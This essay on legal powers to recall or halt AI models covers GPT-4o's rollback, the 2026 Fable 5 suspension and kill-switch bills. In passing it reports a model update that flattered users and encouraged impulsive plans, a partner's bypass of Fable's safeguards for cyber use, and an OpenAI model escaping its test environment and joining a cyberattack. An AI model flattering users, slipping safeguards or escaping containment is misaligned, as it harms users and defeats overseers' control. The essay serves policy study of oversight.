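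The update was quick to distribute, but the investigation before it had lasted 28 months. In April 2024 NHTSA closed that investigation, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had foreseeably misused the system. It immediately opened another into whether the repair was good enough. Cars with the update had been in at least 20 crashes, and part of the remedy required owners to opt in and could easily be reversed by drivers.

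Blumenthal's worry about consumers who ignore recalls hardly applied here, but the repair may have been inadequate. An AI developer could likewise send out a fix within hours that blocks one dangerous request but misses a reworded version of it. A regulator would have to test the repaired model itself and keep collecting reports after the model returned to use.

### What a recall does to an AI model

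A message to a chatbot goes to a data centre, where software passes it to a particular version of a model. To withdraw that version, the developer redirects messages to an older one or returns an error. The developer can also leave the model running but add a filter, slow it down, remove its access to tools or limit it to approved customers.

OpenAI withdrew a model update in this way in 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Three days later OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with a small group of users, though some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. This was a fairly harmless case of the situation Amodei had described.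 No regulator was involved, and the repair was easy because OpenAI had kept an earlier version that it trusted more. Going back would not have solved the problem if the earlier version had had the same fault.

Customers may depend on a model by the time it is withdrawn. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a withdrawn model might be built into companies' sales systems, code-management tools and automated agents, sometimes under another name or through another supplier. A company that switches models may have to check the replacement against its contracts and industry rules. Medical device law bars the FDA from taking devices back from hospitals when removal would be riskier than leaving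 them in use. A recall order for AI could follow this precedent and let a hospital keep a model for a few days while it changed over.

No order can retrieve an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes. They fit on one portable drive and can be downloaded in under two hours at one gigabit per second. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked onto the internet about a week after Meta had offered them to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept spreading.

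In his December statement, Russell proposed that every copy of an open model should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. This would probably fail against anyone determined to avoid it, because the weights are a file of numbers that users can run with software that leaves out the shutdown code. His other proposal, that chips should run only programs proved safe, would be much harder to evade. But it would require the world's chip makers to change their products, and it would do nothing about the chips already in use.

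A government could still limit the damage by requiring websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model. The FAA's orders work a little like this, since they bind airlines as well as the aircraft's manufacturer. An order against a model would stop most businesses from using it, but not a criminal with a private copy. In July 2023 Bengio told Blumenthal that the immediate remedy was to avoid releasing more large models in this form. He was right about the most dangerous models, because no one can be sure of stopping them once they are published.

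### Which existing US powers might reach a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and has sometimes made companies destroy software as well as data. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo app, had to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for security for five years and to delete the algorithms it had developed from customers' images. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could impose these terms on a company that contested them.

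The FTC's power suits cases where a developer built a model from data it had misused, or sold one with false promises of safety. A practice counts as unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Extending that definition to a chatbot that might help a stranger make a weapon would take a long legal argument. The FTC also seems unlikely to try soon. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's policy on AI.

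Product-safety agencies can act when AI is part of something they already regulate. NHTSA can order repairs to driving software, and the FDA can recall a program sold to diagnose disease. But a general-purpose chatbot is neither a car part nor a medical device. The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates any "article" sold for use in the home, and no court has ruled that a program running in a data centre is an article.

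Emergency and trade laws are broader, but mostly aimed at foreign threats. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of antivirus software by the Russian company Kaspersky, and gave customers about 100 days before its updates had to stop. The department could probably do the same to a Chinese chatbot, but not to a model made by an American company in America. A section of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who has proclaimed a war, or a threat of war, close facilities for wire communication. A president might try to use it to disconnect a data centre, but that would also cut off everything else running there.

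The government can also stop buying from a company. In early 2026 the Defense Department tried to exclude Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this step legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court that June. Such an exclusion may cost a developer a lot of money, but its models stay on sale to everyone else.

Private lawsuits can be brought against American companies over domestic dangers. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more frontier models. According to Claims Journal's "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (November 2026), the case relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on warnings about the danger from the companies'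 own leaders. That law lets a judge forbid a practice, so in principle a similar suit could target a model already on sale.

The nonprofits must first show that they have lost money or property themselves. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that staff time diverted to counter a threat to an organisation's work can count as such a loss. The nonprofits must then persuade a judge to halt an industry based on predicted harm, which would be an unusual use of a consumer law. Suits over harm that has already happened have better prospects. Character.AI, which faced several suits from teenagers' families, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Adults could still use the product, and the change came after the deaths that had led to some of the suits.

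### The withdrawal of June 2026

Export control is the only federal power that has taken a major American model off the market. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a smaller group of customers. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

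The government and Anthropic disagree about what went wrong. Rozenshtein reports the government's account as given by David Sacks. A trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon workable. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. This turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without a bypass. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

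On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* adds that the company had strengthened its safeguards.

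This was effectively a recall, and it gives Russell's argument some support. The loss of two products for 18 days led to more safeguards and several promises of cooperation. But Anthropic did not have to show that nobody would get past the safeguards again, and it had said publicly that no developer could show this. Under Russell's condition, Fable 5 might never have returned to the market. The published terms also do not require research into why models can be tricked.

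The legal basis was weak. The letter was of a kind that lets the department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this one relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied to foreigners from every country.

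The essay's main objection is that asking a model a question may not count as receiving an export. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights, and under the rules, an export to someone inside the United States requires a "release" of technology. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

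The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has complained about. This is a serious point, but the rules do not treat a foreigner in the United States as having received a program's source code merely because someone could reconstruct the code from the finished software. The House also seems to have thought that existing law did not cover remote use of controlled technology, since in January 2026 it passed a bill to extend export controls to such use. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

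Even if the order was lawful, it was a poor way to protect the American public. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using a model that the government considered dangerous.

### What Congress might add

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a cyberattack in which OpenAI's models had played a part. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with prompts that told them to pursue complex attacks, and one model had broken out of the test environment. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers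 to use it after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. The second penalty would total at most $7.3 billion a year, so a company whose model earned more than that could afford to disobey unless a court also ordered it to stop. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. The bill would also require incident reports, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026).

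A duty to keep a working off switch is needed because a large developer can't shut down a model just by turning off its own computers. It runs the model in many data centres, some belonging to other companies, and has agents working on its customers' machines. It may not know how long a complete shutdown would take until it has tried one, so the law should require regular drills, much as ships' crews have to practise abandoning ship.

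The bill probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's models were running in its own test environment, where it could already stop them, but it lacked enough monitoring and isolation to do so in time. A government order would have come even later, because officials would first have had to hear of the incident. The switch would be more useful against a model that kept causing harm for days while its developer played down the problem or hesitated to give up the income.

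The SAFE AI Act draft would instead give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model, whether it is already in use or awaiting release. The government's model testers work at Commerce, so it should be better at judging whether a fault is real, while Homeland Security knows more about protecting hospitals and power grids from attack. Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026, but if it passed both as they stand, a developer could get different instructions from the two departments about the same model.

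### The European Union's power to recall models

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law that covers withdrawing a released model. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also request that a provider comply with its duties under the Act, or reduce a serious risk found in an official evaluation. It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, but has apparently not yet used them to withdraw a model.

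Article 93 is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because a provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, which the House bill's highest daily penalty would take 150 days to reach.

The Commission usually begins by gathering information. It can demand documents and evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. It may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic's agreement with the Commerce Department was similar in substance, but EU law sets out the steps in advance and gives the provider a right to be heard. The provider can also challenge the Commission's decision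 in the EU's courts.

These steps would be slow in an emergency, although the Commission can shorten some of them in urgent cases. The power also applies only within the EU. The Commission could make a company stop offering a model there, but Americans could still use it, and so could anyone who had already downloaded the weights. A company might apply the fix worldwide if it found it easier to run one version everywhere, as some have done with European privacy rules, but Article 93 would not require it to.

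### Guarding against mistakes and political misuse

Recalling a model by mistake can do more harm than wrongly delaying its release, because people already rely on it, and may even make them less safe. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that more than 100 security researchers objected to the June order, saying that the blanket ban hampered legitimate defensive security work. Anthropic warned that withdrawing every model with a narrow weakness like Fable's would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but government testers had found as early as 2024 that publicly known tricks got past most models' safeguards.

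A law can reduce this danger by requiring officials to choose the mildest measure that would work. If one kind of request is dangerous, the developer might block only those requests. If only skilled attackers can exploit a fault, officials might limit the model to approved users, as they did with Mythos 5 after two weeks. Before officials withdraw a model from everyone, they should have to explain in writing why a milder measure would not be enough.

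The June letter also gave Anthropic no details of the government's concern, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. A company cannot fix a fault that officials refuse to describe. Some evidence will be too sensitive to publish, but officials can show it to cleared employees and a judge. A workable timetable could follow the FDA's food powers, with officials ordering a halt and the company getting a hearing within two days. The order should then expire after a few weeks unless officials prove their case to someone outside their department.

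Political misuse is harder to prevent, because an official with a grudge can usually find a real weakness to cite. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, celebrated the order as proof the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. This does not prove the order was a punishment, and Sacks called it a reluctant last resort. But nobody outside the government could rule out a political motive, and that alone would make other companies wary of criticising an administration with the same power.

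The best protection is to make officials run the same test on competing models before an order becomes final. If Fable 5 and a rival's model fail in the same way, the government should have to restrict both or neither, unless it can point to a relevant difference. The government's model testers could do this comparison in days if they had access to the models and political appointees could not change the results. The law would also have to stop officials from using other powers, including export letters, to address the same kind of danger, because an official who expected an unfavorable comparison could otherwise use those powers to avoid it.

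Anthropic responded to the loss of its two models by asking for a recall law. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".
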